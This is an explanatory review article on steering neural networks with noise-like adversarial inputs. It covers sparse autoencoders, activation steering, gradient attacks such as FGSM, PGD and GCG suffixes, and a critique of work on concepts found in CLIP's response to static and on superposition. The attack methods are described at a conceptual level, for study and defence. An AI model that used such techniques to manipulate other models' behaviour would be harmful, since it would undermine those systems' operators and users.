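# Adversarial steering of AI models with noise that activates their internal features

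## Internal features, noise and adversarial inputs

A neural network computes an output from its input using a very large set of numbers, called weights, that are set during training. It can process any input in the right format, including television static or a line of scrambled characters, and researchers sometimes find patterns in the intermediate numbers that they associate with recognisable concepts, such as a dog or a bridge. In adversarial steering with noise, an attacker searches for an input that looks meaningless to a person but produces the pattern associated with a chosen concept, hoping that this will change the model's behaviour to match.

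The idea draws on interpretability research, which studies what networks compute internally, and on adversarial machine learning. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes the latter field as the study of attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of machine learning systems. The two fields tend to offer different evidence, since an interpretability paper may show only that an internal value changed and a security paper only that an output did.

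### Tokens, patches and the residual stream

Most current language models and many image models are transformers, which are networks built as a stack of similar layers. Before a language model processes a text, software cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers (a vector) for each one. A vision transformer cuts a picture into small square patches and converts the colour values of each patch into a vector. A vision-language model takes images and text and answers in text. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) reports that such models often use a vision transformer to encode the image before combining it with the text.

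A network's activations are the numbers it computes internally while processing an input. They change with the input even though the weights stay fixed, so an attacker who controls only the input can influence them, but indirectly.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, set out the picture of a transformer that much interpretability work relies on. Each token or patch has one running vector, the residual stream. Every layer reads from the stream, computes something and adds the result back:

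stream after the layer = stream before it + attention output + MLP output

Attention moves information from one token's stream to another's, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) transforms each token's vector separately. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. A language model converts the final vector into a probability for every possible next token. Whatever one layer adds stays available to later layers unless one of them removes it, so a disturbance in the input may reach the output or disappear on the way.

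### Concepts as directions

Single entries in an activation vector, called neurons, often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers look for concepts in directions. An activation vector with 1,000 entries is a point in a space of 1,000 dimensions, and a direction in that space mixes many entries in fixed proportions. A feature is a direction that tends to correspond to a recognisable concept. Researchers measure its strength by multiplying the activation and the direction entry by entry and adding up the products. Models appear to store more features than a layer has dimensions, an arrangement known as superposition, so the directions overlap.

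It is unsettled how far this picture holds. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, separate a strong claim, that all the features a network uses are directions, from a weak one, that some are. Some language models represent the days of the week as points around a circle, which is evidence against the strong claim. The weak claim is hard to refute, and evidence for one concept in one model does not automatically apply to other concepts or models. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, use a stricter definition of a feature, under which its activation must both predict the concept's expression and be causally relevant to it. The looser definition, which requires only correspondence to a concept, suits the study of noise attacks better because it leaves open whether the model uses the direction, which an attacker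 needs to find out.

Researchers use probes to read such directions and activation steering to write to them. A probe is a simple classifier trained on activations to detect one property. To build one, a researcher might run the model on a thousand sentences about bridges and a thousand about other things, record the activations at one layer, and fit a weighted sum that separates the two groups. In activation steering, the researcher replaces an activation x with x + αd while the model runs, where d is a feature's direction and α sets the strength, and then observes the output.

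This kind of steering requires access to the model's internals. Someone who can only submit inputs has to find one that shifts the activations in the same way when the model processes it. Such an input may not exist, and if it does, it may also change other features.

### Sparse autoencoders

A probe needs a property chosen in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It is a small network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, applied the method to small language models, and Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, extended it to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. The approximation is

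x ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Here x is the activation, b is a fixed vector called the bias, dᵢ is the direction of feature i, and fᵢ(x) is that feature's strength, which is never negative. The SAE's encoder computes the strengths from x, and its decoder adds up the directions. With each direction scaled to length 1, training minimises the average over many recorded activations of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x)

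where x̂ is the reconstruction, the right-hand side of the approximation above. The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which makes it expensive to use much of the dictionary, and λ sets the exchange rate between the two.

An example with invented numbers shows the trade. Take an activation space of two dimensions and three features: "dog" with direction (1, 0), "bridge" with (0, 1) and "music" with (0.6, 0.8). Let the bias be (0.1, 0.1), λ be 0.1 and the activation be (2.0, 2.5). Two of the possible descriptions are:

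| Dog | Bridge | Music | Reconstruction | Squared error | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3 | (1.9, 2.5) | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 1.9 | 2.4 | 0 | (2.0, 2.5) | 0 | 0.43 | 0.43 |

The description that uses only "music" is slightly wrong but has the lower loss, so training favours it. An input that pushed the activation partway towards both "dog" and "bridge" could therefore register as "music".

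A person, or often another language model, then examines the inputs that activate a feature most strongly and proposes a label. Templeton and colleagues require evidence that the labelled concept is reliably present when the feature is active, which they call specificity, and that intervening on the feature produces relevant behaviour. Static that activates a "dog" feature is a failure of specificity, since there is no dog. The static may also produce activations unlike any in the SAE's training data, in which case there is less reason to trust the label.

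The features found by sparse autoencoders (SAEs) also don't capture everything in a model's activations. Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with up to 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a given token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. An attack could act through the part that the SAE leaves out without showing up in any feature.

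### Random noise and optimised noise

Random noise is an input, or a change to an input, drawn at random. Optimised noise can look just as meaningless, but someone has searched for it to produce a chosen effect.

The search usually uses gradients. The attacker picks a number to increase, such as the strength of the "dog" feature. For each colour value in the picture, the gradient gives a slope, which is how fast the chosen number would change if that value rose a little. Backpropagation, a standard procedure, computes all the slopes in one backward pass through the network. The attacker raises the values with positive slopes and lowers those with negative slopes, then computes new slopes for the altered picture and repeats.

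A picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values. Suppose that moving any one of them by a single step on the usual scale from 0 to 255 changes the feature by 0.001, up or down. Moving every value one step in a random direction typically shifts the feature by about 0.4, because the effects mostly cancel. If each value instead moves one step in whichever direction raises the feature, the effects add up to about 150. The figure of 0.001 is invented, and in a real network the effect of each step changes as the picture changes, but a network that barely reacts to random noise may still be highly vulnerable to optimised noise.

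An adversarial search can try to increase the activation of an internal feature, which is called a feature-level attack, or the probability of some output. Text needs a different procedure because tokens cannot be changed in small steps. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a 2023 method, uses gradients to shortlist token swaps and then tests them. The result is an adversarial suffix, a usually nonsensical string of tokens appended to a prompt.

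Attacks that alter an existing picture normally work within a perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make. If u is the picture, δ the change and s the number to increase, the task is to

maximise s(u + δ), with no entry of δ larger than ε in either direction

A budget of ε = 16/255 lets each colour value change by at most 16 steps out of 255, about 6% of its range. After each gradient step, the attacker trims any change that exceeds this limit. Other budgets cap the number of altered values or the overall size of the change. The limit is meant to keep the altered picture close to the original for a human viewer, so an attacker who starts from static has no picture to preserve and may not need a limit. A universal perturbation is a single fixed δ that works on many different pictures, and it is much harder to find than a separate δ for each.

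### Access and success rates

Computing gradients requires the model's weights. An attack is called white-box if the attacker has the weights and black-box otherwise. Vassilev and colleagues define white-box more strictly, as full knowledge of the system, including the training data, and call partial knowledge grey-box. For noise attacks, the weights are the most important part of that knowledge. Anyone can download an open-weight model and compute its gradients, whereas a commercial service normally accepts only queries.

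A black-box attacker has two main options. One is to query the target many times and estimate from its scores or answers which changes help. The other is to optimise the noise on a substitute model whose weights are available, then submit it to the target. Success on a model other than the one used to optimise the noise is called transfer.

Studies summarise their results as an attack success rate, the share of attempts that meet the study's own definition of success. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that a human or automatic judge has to decide each case, and that two rates are comparable only if they estimate comparable quantities and measure them validly. The success rate also depends on how many tries are allowed. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, note that if attempts are independent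 and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. An attack that works 1% of the time therefore has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 attempts, even though the attack itself is no better.

The most important distinction for steering is between disruption, which changes the model's output in any way, and injection, which makes the model produce content the attacker chose. Making a classifier label a cat as a toaster is disruption, but it is also injection only if the attacker chose that label. A study may count either as a success.

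### Four questions for any noise attack

Whether noise can steer a model comes down to four questions:

1. Does the input move the feature?
2. Does the model use that feature?
3. Does behaviour change in the way the attacker chose?
4. Does the attack work without access to the model's weights?

Measuring activations shows whether an input changes a feature's strength. The measurement is most informative when compared with the effect of random noise of the same size, or with the feature's usual strength when the concept is actually present.

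Such a measurement doesn't show whether the model uses the feature. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) raises this as a main limitation of probes, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes that a probe can succeed on activations that have no causal connection to the output. The same caution applies to SAEs. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025), Arad, Mueller and Belinkov distinguish input features, which mainly capture patterns in the model's input, from output features, which have an understandable effect on its output, and report that few features score highly as both. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) describes an SAE's encoder as the part that detects and its decoder as the part that generates. When the two have separate weights, noise can raise the encoder's reading without adding much of the decoder's direction to the stream, and researchers usually steer by adding the decoder's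 direction. To find out whether the model uses a feature, researchers have to strengthen or remove it and measure how the output changes.

Even if the model uses the feature, the attacker may not get the intended behaviour. Activation steering can add one direction and leave the rest of the activation unchanged, but noise enters through the input and usually disturbs many features at once. A picture optimised for "bridge" might lead a vision-language model to describe a bridge, or it might make the model produce gibberish, which is disruption rather than steering. The feature's effect may also differ from its label. For example, a direction that responds to insults could trigger a polite refusal.

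An attack that produces the chosen behaviour may depend on the exact weights used in the search. Another model can represent the same concept along a different direction, or respond differently to changes in the same pixels. The attack can also fail on the same model if the service running it resizes or compresses images first, because this alters the chosen colour values.

An attacker can make a model produce chosen words by optimising an input directly for that output, even if the model's weights are secret and nobody has examined its features. Researchers would still have to measure the model's activations and intervene on them to learn whether the attack worked by activating a recognisable concept.

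## Concepts found in a vision model's response to pure static

Suresh, Joseph and colleagues (2025), in *From Noise to Narrative*, ran static through an image model, trained SAEs on the activations, and found features they could match to dogs, sharks and bookshelves. They write that their findings open an attack surface, a new way for attackers to get at a model, although none of their experiments is an attack. How much the findings would help an attacker depends partly on whether the features come from the model, and some may come from the SAEs instead.

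### Features from static, names from photographs

The image model is a vision transformer from CLIP, a system that learned to match pictures with their captions. CLIP can label a picture by choosing the candidate label whose text is closest to it. The version in this study, ViT-B/32, splits a 224-by-224-pixel picture into 49 patches and processes them in 12 layers, with a residual stream of 768 dimensions.

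To make the static, Suresh and colleagues drew each colour value independently from a normal distribution, cut off anything beyond three standard deviations, and rescaled the values to the range of an ordinary picture. This gives coloured speckle around mid-grey, with a standard deviation of about 42 on the scale from 0 to 255. They made 1.3 million of these pictures to match the number of training photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection sorted into 1,000 categories. They then trained a separate SAE with 49,152 features for each layer, only on the activations produced by the static.

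Looking at static doesn't reveal what a feature represents, so the researchers used photographs to name a random sample of the features. They ran 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures through the model and, for each feature, collected the 16 pictures with the highest average activation across patches. In layer 3, one feature responded most to repetitive textures such as dishrags, and another to birds in front of water. Layer 6 had features for furry dogs, for cheeseburgers and similar food, and for watermarks. Layer 12 had features for elephants, cat faces and jack-o'-lanterns.

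Each sampled feature then went through two tests. One is semantic purity, which measures whether the feature's 16 top pictures show the same kind of thing. CLIP's text encoder converts the label of each picture into a vector, and the purity is the average cosine similarity of those vectors, which is 1 if they all point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. A feature counts as interpretable if its purity is at least 0.75.

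Steerability measures whether the feature's direction can change the model's answer. The researchers take 32 neutral pictures, which don't activate the feature, and add the direction to the residual stream at strength α. They pick α by trying a range of values. The feature passes only if the model's answer for all 32 pictures changes to the most common label among the feature's top pictures.

Suresh and colleagues plot the share of features that pass each test in each layer but give no percentages in the text. They describe "a very large portion" of the features as interpretable and "a non-negligible number" as steerable, particularly in the early and middle layers. They argue that both counts are too low, because a feature for something outside ImageNet's 1,000 categories is unlikely to pass.

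A feature may pass the demanding steerability test without being a concept in the everyday sense. Many features in the early layers respond to texture, and a direction that makes the later layers respond to 32 pictures as if they showed woven cloth could change the label of all 32 to "dishrag".

A bigger problem with purity is that it has no baseline. Every direction in activation space, even a random one, has 16 pictures that score highest on it. CLIP's training places pictures with similar content near each other, so the top pictures for an arbitrary direction may well resemble one another. Suresh and colleagues offer the two tests as evidence that the features are not artefacts of the SAE. The tests can show that only if arbitrary directions usually fail them, and the researchers don't report whether they do. They also don't report how similar 16 randomly picked labels would be, so it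 is hard to judge how strict the 0.75 threshold is.

### Agreement between separately trained SAEs

Features that reappear in a second training run are less likely to be accidents. Suresh and colleagues trained two sets of SAEs on static, each set starting from different random values, and measured their overlap with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of concepts found by both SAEs by the number found by either. The overlap was 35% in the first three layers, 14% at layers 5 and 6, and 25% in the deeper layers. The index is lower than the share of each SAE's concepts that the other also found. If each SAE finds 100 concepts, an index of 14% means that they share about 25, and 35% means about 52. The researchers also worked from a random sample of features, so they could have missed matches outside it.

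They read the dip as a sign that the model's middle layers explore a wide range of possible concepts before the later layers settle on a few. A more ordinary explanation for the low figures is that SAEs trained on normal data disagree too. The Kempner Institute's *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-Language Model Embedding Spaces* describes SAEs trained from five random starting points on the vectors that models such as CLIP produce for real pictures and text. On the paper's measure of stability, the full set of 4,096 concepts scored only 0.16, while the 512 concepts that contributed most to the reconstructions scored 0.92. This measure differs from the Jaccard index, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but low overall agreement can occur without static.

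Part of the dip may come from the SAEs, because their training settings differed between layers, with learning rates that varied by a factor of 100. A version weighted by how much each feature contributes, like the one from the Kempner Institute, would help settle whether the static produces a stable core of features in every layer.

### Random networks and random dictionaries

Researchers have tested SAEs against two kinds of random baseline. One randomises the network's weights to check whether the features depend on anything the network learned. The other keeps the trained network and randomises part of the SAE.

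In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies of these models with random weights. Another language model wrote an explanation for each of 100 features per SAE, and each explanation was scored on how well it predicted which tokens activated the feature. Scores were similar for the trained and random networks, especially among the larger models.

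A random network can do this well because it preserves some of the structure in its input. Each token always enters it as the same vector, which an SAE can detect. Heap and colleagues found that features from random networks tended to respond to one or a few tokens, in both early and late layers. In the trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, which fits the idea that they capture something more abstract. The automatic scores did not reflect this difference.

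In the same study, Heap and colleagues ran an experiment similar to the one on CLIP. They replaced the vector of every token entering a trained language model with fresh Gaussian noise and trained SAEs on the resulting activations. Explanations of the SAEs' features scored close to chance. This is compatible with the CLIP result because the two studies named their features differently. In the language experiment, the explanations had to predict which tokens activated a feature. The noise had no connection to the tokens, so the researchers expected chance performance. They didn't run the noise-trained SAEs on real text, the equivalent of showing photographs to CLIP. The comparison shows how much of the meaning in the CLIP study comes from the photographs.

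Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026), in *The Signs Were Always There*, found a much sharper difference between trained and random networks without using an SAE. They record only whether each entry of the residual stream is positive or negative, and look for entries whose signs agree across the tokens of one concept. They detected all 175 concepts they tried in trained versions of the language models Qwen 3.5-4B and Gemma 3-4B, and none in versions with random weights. In a random version of a third model, Mistral 7B, they detected 11. Training therefore creates concept structure that at least one method can distinguish from chance. This doesn't validate the features of an SAE, which can still score well on a network without that structure.

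Nalagatla and colleagues also applied their method to two trained vision transformers, but neither they nor Heap and colleagues tested CLIP. A CLIP model with random weights might partly pass the purity test, since pictures of the same thing often share colours and textures. It would almost certainly fail the steerability test, because its labels would be meaningless. The steerable features in CLIP therefore depend on the model's training, but might not depend on the SAE having found anything in particular.

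Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, examined that possibility by randomising the SAE. They trained SAEs on the language models Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B while holding part of each SAE at or near its random starting values. In one version the directions stayed completely fixed, in another the encoder did, and in a third the directions could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting point. These handicapped SAEs came close to fully trained ones:

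| Test | Partly random SAE | Fully trained SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Quality of automatic explanations | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting known concepts with a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing one fact without disturbing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The last row matters most for steering because it involves intervening on the model. If features with largely random directions allow edits as precise as those from learned features, a successful intervention is weak evidence that the SAE found a direction the model uses. The result is limited, though, because a largely random direction leaves a lot of room for learning. A direction can keep a similarity of 0.8 with its random start and still gain a learned component 0.6 times its length.

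In a separate test, Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, most of them rare. Three of four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, almost exclusively the most common ones. The fourth recovered 43%.

The CLIP experiment lacks a comparison with random directions drawn from the same layers and put through the same purity and steerability tests. If far fewer of the random directions passed, that would be good evidence that the activity caused by static lines up with concepts the model learned. For now, it's reasonable to accept that static produces structured activity in CLIP, but too early to accept that this activity represents concepts such as dogs and bookshelves.

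### More active features in scrambled inputs

A second set of experiments used ordinary inputs that the researchers scrambled to different degrees. This time Suresh and colleagues trained the SAEs on intact material: ImageNet photographs for CLIP, and web text for a Pythia language model with 160 million weights. They then cut photographs into squares and shuffled them, or shuffled texts in chunks of 1 to 30 words, and counted how many features were active on average. The effect was largest at layer 6 for images and layer 9 for text:

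| Input | Intact | Large pieces | Medium pieces | Small pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images, layer 6 | 966 | 974 (112 pixels) | 987 (56 pixels) | 1,004 (28 pixels) |
| Text, layer 9 | 68 | 71 (30 words) | 91 (6 words) | 149 (1 word) |

Suresh and colleagues conclude that the models use more concepts as their input becomes less coherent. The increase of 81 features for text more than doubles the count, and the count grows by a similar proportion or more in layers 10 and 11. The increase of 38 for images is only about 4%, and the count changes by less than 1% in every other layer of CLIP.

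The image SAEs also do little to simplify the activations. Any point in a space of 768 dimensions can be written as a sum of at most 768 suitable directions, and these SAEs typically use more than that. The sparsity penalty λ at layer 6 was only 0.00000001, so training barely penalised the SAE for using many features. Nearly a thousand features are active for every patch of an intact photograph, so it's hard to treat each one as a concept the model has recognised.

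The shuffled squares in the images also don't line up with CLIP's patches, which are 32 pixels wide. With 28-pixel squares, each of the 49 patches contains parts of four different squares, with hard edges between them. With 56-pixel squares, 33 patches contain such edges, and with 112-pixel squares, 13 do. The number of extra features falls roughly in line with the number of these patches, from 38 to 21 to 8. Some of the extra activity may therefore be a response to edges created by the shuffling rather than to the loss of meaning.

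The text result avoids these problems but has a different weakness. Scrambled text lies outside the SAE's training data, so a dictionary suited to normal sentences may need more entries to describe the unusual activations, even if the language model isn't using more concepts in any meaningful sense. The lack of any effect in the first few layers is equally consistent with this explanation and the researchers' own, because each word enters the model as the same vector whatever surrounds it.

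Two measurements could distinguish between the explanations. If the SAE reconstructs scrambled text much less accurately than intact text, the labels of the extra features are less trustworthy. If an SAE trained on scrambled text represents it with as few features as normal text needs, the increase comes from the dictionary. Suresh and colleagues report neither measurement, but they do show that the feature count is related to the model's mistakes. A simple classifier using only the number of active features at layer 6 could predict whether CLIP would mislabel an intact photograph with an AUC of 0.65, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. An unusual photograph could easily cause errors in both CLIP and the SAE, so this result also fits either explanation.

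### Predicting and reducing hallucinations

The remaining experiments link features to a model's written output. Suresh and colleagues asked Gemma 2B-IT, a small chat model from Google, to summarise 1,006 articles. A separate model scored each summary from 0 to 1 for hallucination, meaning content the article doesn't support. The researchers recorded how strongly each article activated the features of publicly available SAEs, then fitted a linear model to predict the hallucination score from those activations alone.

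Features from layer 13 gave the best predictions on articles left out of the fitting, with an R² of 0.271 (about 27% of the variation in scores). Accuracy in predicting whether a score would be above or below the median was 73.0%, compared with 50% for guessing. Features from layer 18 predicted the scores no better than chance.

To test for cause and effect, the researchers took the ten of layer 11's 16,384 features that mattered most to the prediction and set them to zero while Gemma processed the article. In the quarter of cases with the highest hallucination scores (252 cases), the mean score fell from 0.91 to 0.72. After the change, a summary of an article about elderly care in Wales no longer included an invented completion date for an official review.

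This is the study's best evidence that a model uses some of these features, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The researchers selected these summaries for their very high scores, so almost any change to them would tend to lower the average. Suppressing ten randomly chosen features in the same cases would show how much of the drop comes from this selection, but the researchers don't report trying this.

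The experiment also has less to do with noise than the paper's title implies. The articles and the SAEs' training data were both ordinary text. Suresh and colleagues didn't test whether scrambling the articles would make Gemma hallucinate more, or whether noise activates the same features that are behind the hallucinations. Suppressing those features made the summaries more faithful, which is useful for feature monitoring but doesn't show that an outsider could use such features to insert chosen content.

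### From noise features to an attack

An attack using static would need an image that activates a chosen feature strongly enough to change the model's output in a chosen way. Suresh and colleagues tested these two steps separately. They trained SAEs on the model's activations in response to static, and they changed CLIP's labels by adding a feature's direction inside the model. They didn't show that static can push the residual stream as far along that direction as their intervention did. They could choose whatever intervention strength worked best, and they don't compare it with the strength the same feature reaches on static or on photographs of the concept it is named after.

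The appendices contain more example features, training settings and hallucination benchmarks, but no attack experiment. Suresh and colleagues acknowledge in their impact statement that they "do not present immediately actionable recipes" for adversarial use. *Why AI Models Hallucinate and How to Fix Them*, an article from Mila, the Quebec institute where all five researchers work, makes stronger claims. It describes the hallucination method as ready for deployment and says it could be extended to "hijacking attempts", but it also gives no data on any attack.

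As a simple first test, the researchers could have sorted their 1.3 million static pictures by the strength of a "dog" feature and checked whether CLIP labels the top ones as dogs more often than the rest. Even the top pictures would probably steer CLIP poorly. If a feature's strength follows a normal distribution across static pictures, the strongest of 1.3 million lies only about five standard deviations above the average. Optimised noise can move a feature much further, so an attacker who wants to activate a particular feature would optimise the input, as researchers do in one-token attacks on SAE features. The attacker could take the feature's direction from an SAE trained on ordinary data.

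## Why noise-like changes can move unrelated features

Arithmetic mostly explains why optimised noise activates features better than static does. It is less clear why a pattern with no visible connection to dogs should activate a "dog" feature in particular. One explanation is that features overlap inside the network, so moving one also moves others. Another is that the noise contains real evidence of dogs that people can't see.

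### How small changes add up

The simplest case is a feature whose strength is a weighted sum of the 150,528 colour values in a 224-by-224-pixel picture. Suppose that the values run from 0 to 1 and that each has a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01. Changing one value by 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary image file, moves the sum by only 0.00004. If every change follows the sign of its weight, the effects add up to

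150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 5.9

If chance decides the direction of each change, the typical total grows only with the square root of the number of values:

√150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 0.015

Optimised noise is therefore about 388 times (the square root of 150,528) as effective as random noise of the same strength. To match optimised noise that changes each value by one step, random noise would have to change each value by about 388 steps, and only 255 are available. The static that Suresh and colleagues gave CLIP, with values typically 42 steps from mid-grey, would shift this sum by only about 0.64.

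Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed that neural networks are vulnerable to small changes mainly because those changes add up across many input values. If a weighted sum has n input values, the weights have an average size of m, and each value can change by at most ε, then the sum can change by at most εmn. With ε fixed, an attacker can therefore change the sum more in a larger picture, provided the weights don't shrink.

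Goodfellow and colleagues argued that a neural network is close enough to a weighted sum for the same method to work. Their fast gradient sign method calculates once how the network's error changes with each input value, then moves every value by ε in the direction that raises the error. With ε set to a quarter of the brightness range, it made a small network misclassify 89.4% of pictures of handwritten digits. Training with optimised noise cut the error rate on attacked pictures to 17.9%, while training with random noise of the same maximum size left it between 86% and 90%.

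Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) proved a similar square-root rule in *Robustness of classifiers*. For a linear classifier with d input values, random noise typically has to be about √d times as long as the shortest change that alters the label. The rule extends to nonlinear classifiers if the decision boundary, the surface where two labels tie, is nearly flat around the picture. They also found that the factor falls to √(d/m) for an attacker who can only combine m randomly chosen directions. With 1% of the directions, the attacker's change needs to be only ten times as long as the best possible one, so noise can be far from optimal and still work.

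However, the strict version of the linear explanation is wrong. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that a network's output bends noticeably even over small changes to a picture, and bends more along the direction of a gradient attack than along random directions. This doesn't contradict Fawzi and colleagues' result, because the network's scores can bend while the boundary between two labels stays nearly flat. But it means 388 is only a guide to the scale of the advantage, which will differ between networks and features.

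Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, compared adversarial and random noise on a CLIP model of the same type as the one in the static experiments. They took 10,000 pictures that the model labelled correctly before an attack and incorrectly after it. When they added random noise instead, the model still labelled 98% of them correctly. They don't give the size of the random noise, so the result fits the theory but doesn't test the ratio.

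### Superposition and interference

A layer with 768 dimensions has room for only 768 directions at right angles to one another, but for many more that are nearly at right angles. A network can therefore store thousands of features in superposition, as long as only a few are active at once. The drawback is interference, which means that activating one feature slightly changes the reading of others. If the activation x is a sum of features with strengths aᵢ and directions dᵢ of length 1, the reading for feature j is

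dⱼ · x = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (dᵢ · dⱼ), summed over every other feature i

The first term is the feature's own strength and the sum is the interference. On ordinary inputs the sum is small because most strengths are zero. Gorton and Lewis (2025) point out in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that a network can also learn a threshold that removes weak readings. Both protections work for typical inputs, but an attacker can look for an input that makes the interference add up.

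Suppose that a hundred features are at right angles to one another and that each overlaps the target feature by 0.05. Moving one of them by 0.1 changes the target's reading by 0.005, which a threshold of, say, 0.2 would remove. Moving all hundred by 0.1 in the right direction changes it by

100 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5

This passes the threshold, although none of the hundred features is related to the target's concept. A later layer that reads the target's direction gets the same signal as if the concept were present at a strength of 0.5. With random directions, the typical change would be only 0.05.

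Interference could explain why the attacker's noise looks meaningless. A picture optimised this way contains faint traces of a hundred unrelated things, and a person has no reason to see the target among them. The example assumes that the attacker can find colour changes that move all hundred features as required. Whether this is possible depends on the earlier layers.

### Experiments on small networks

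Researchers can test this explanation in toy models, which are tiny networks trained on artificial data with known features. They vary the amount of superposition and measure how vulnerability changes. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) found that vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed and closely followed the number of features per dimension. The paper makes only tentative claims about how much this explains in real networks.

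Gorton and Lewis extended the experiment using networks that are trained to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and then reconstruct them. They controlled superposition through sparsity, the probability that a feature is absent from a given input, because networks store more features when each one is rare. They then attacked 30 networks with changes a tenth as long as the average input. Vulnerability generally rose with superposition but dipped where the networks arranged features in opposite pairs, so the arrangement of features matters as well as their number.

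Changing the sparsity changes both the amount of superposition and the inputs under attack. Gorton and Lewis argue that the change in inputs should make the sparser networks look more robust, which would hide part of superposition's effect.

They also tested the reverse by training networks to be more robust, using attacked inputs for half the training examples. This adversarial training made the networks more robust and reduced their superposition. In a pair of networks that they examined closely, the ordinary one had about twice as much interference as the robust one. This is what one would expect if superposition causes vulnerability, but on its own it shows only that training for robustness reduces superposition.

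Stevinson and colleagues controlled superposition more directly. Each input to their network contains separate evidence for several classes, and the correct answer is the class with the most total evidence. The network must compress the input into a layer with a fixed number of dimensions before it answers. An attack counts as successful only if it changes the network's answer without changing the correct one.

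When the layer had one dimension per class, the network stored the classes at right angles and 1,000 attempted attacks all failed. The researchers then added classes without adding dimensions. The table gives the share of inputs that the networks still classified correctly under attack:

| Width of the layer | 1 class per dimension | 2 per dimension | 3 per dimension | 4 per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
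| 2 dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| 5 dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

Extra classes also make the task harder, because more classes score close to the leading one, but that can't explain most of the drop. Accuracy was 87.2% with ten classes in five dimensions, but 11.1% with only eight classes in two dimensions. This is the best evidence that superposition can cause vulnerability.

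Stevinson and colleagues also derived a formula for the most effective change to an input, and real attacks closely matched it, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97. This match is weaker evidence for the role of overlap than it seems, because a gradient attack on their linear network would follow nearly the same formula whether or not the features overlapped.

### Evidence from image classifiers

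Nobody in these studies could adjust superposition throughout a full-sized network, so Gorton and Lewis used versions of ResNet18, an 18-layer image classifier, that other researchers had trained to resist attacks of different sizes. They trained SAEs on each version and used the reconstruction error as a proxy for superposition, reasoning that more crowded features are harder to separate. The error was lower in more robust networks.

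SAE reconstruction error is a questionable stand-in for superposition. Robust training might make the activations vary along fewer dimensions, which would make them easier for an SAE to reconstruct even if the features were just as crowded within those dimensions. Korznikov and colleagues also showed, in their test on artificial data, that an SAE can reconstruct activations fairly well while missing most of the true features. The ResNet18 result therefore shows that robustness and low SAE error occur together, but not that reducing superposition would make ResNet18 more robust.

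Gorton and Lewis also counted active features in attacked pictures. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats gradient steps while limiting the total change to the picture, raised the average number in the last of ResNet18's four stages from 126 to 351. Interference should produce such an increase. However, the one-step method from Goodfellow and colleagues raised the average only to 128, and Gorton and Lewis didn't test random noise of the same size. As with scrambled text, some of the extra features may appear because the SAE represents unfamiliar activations poorly.

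Stevinson and colleagues came closer to a direct test by inserting a narrow layer just before the final step of a vision transformer. They trained it on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and varied the width of the narrow layer. From the overlaps between the classes in this layer, they predicted how an attack would affect the scores of classes other than the original and the new label. An attack that turned a truck into a car, for example, also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the one for "ship". The table shows how well the predictions matched the attacks, along with the network's accuracy, for a budget of 2/255:

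| Dimensions | Correlation with prediction | Accuracy on normal pictures | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

The overlaps affect which other classes an attack disturbs. But giving the classes enough room to avoid overlapping barely improved accuracy under attack, so superposition in this layer can't be the main source of the classifier's vulnerability. The main source might be superposition in earlier layers, which the experiment didn't change, or something else. Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, but not that it is necessary.

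### Predictive patterns that people can't see

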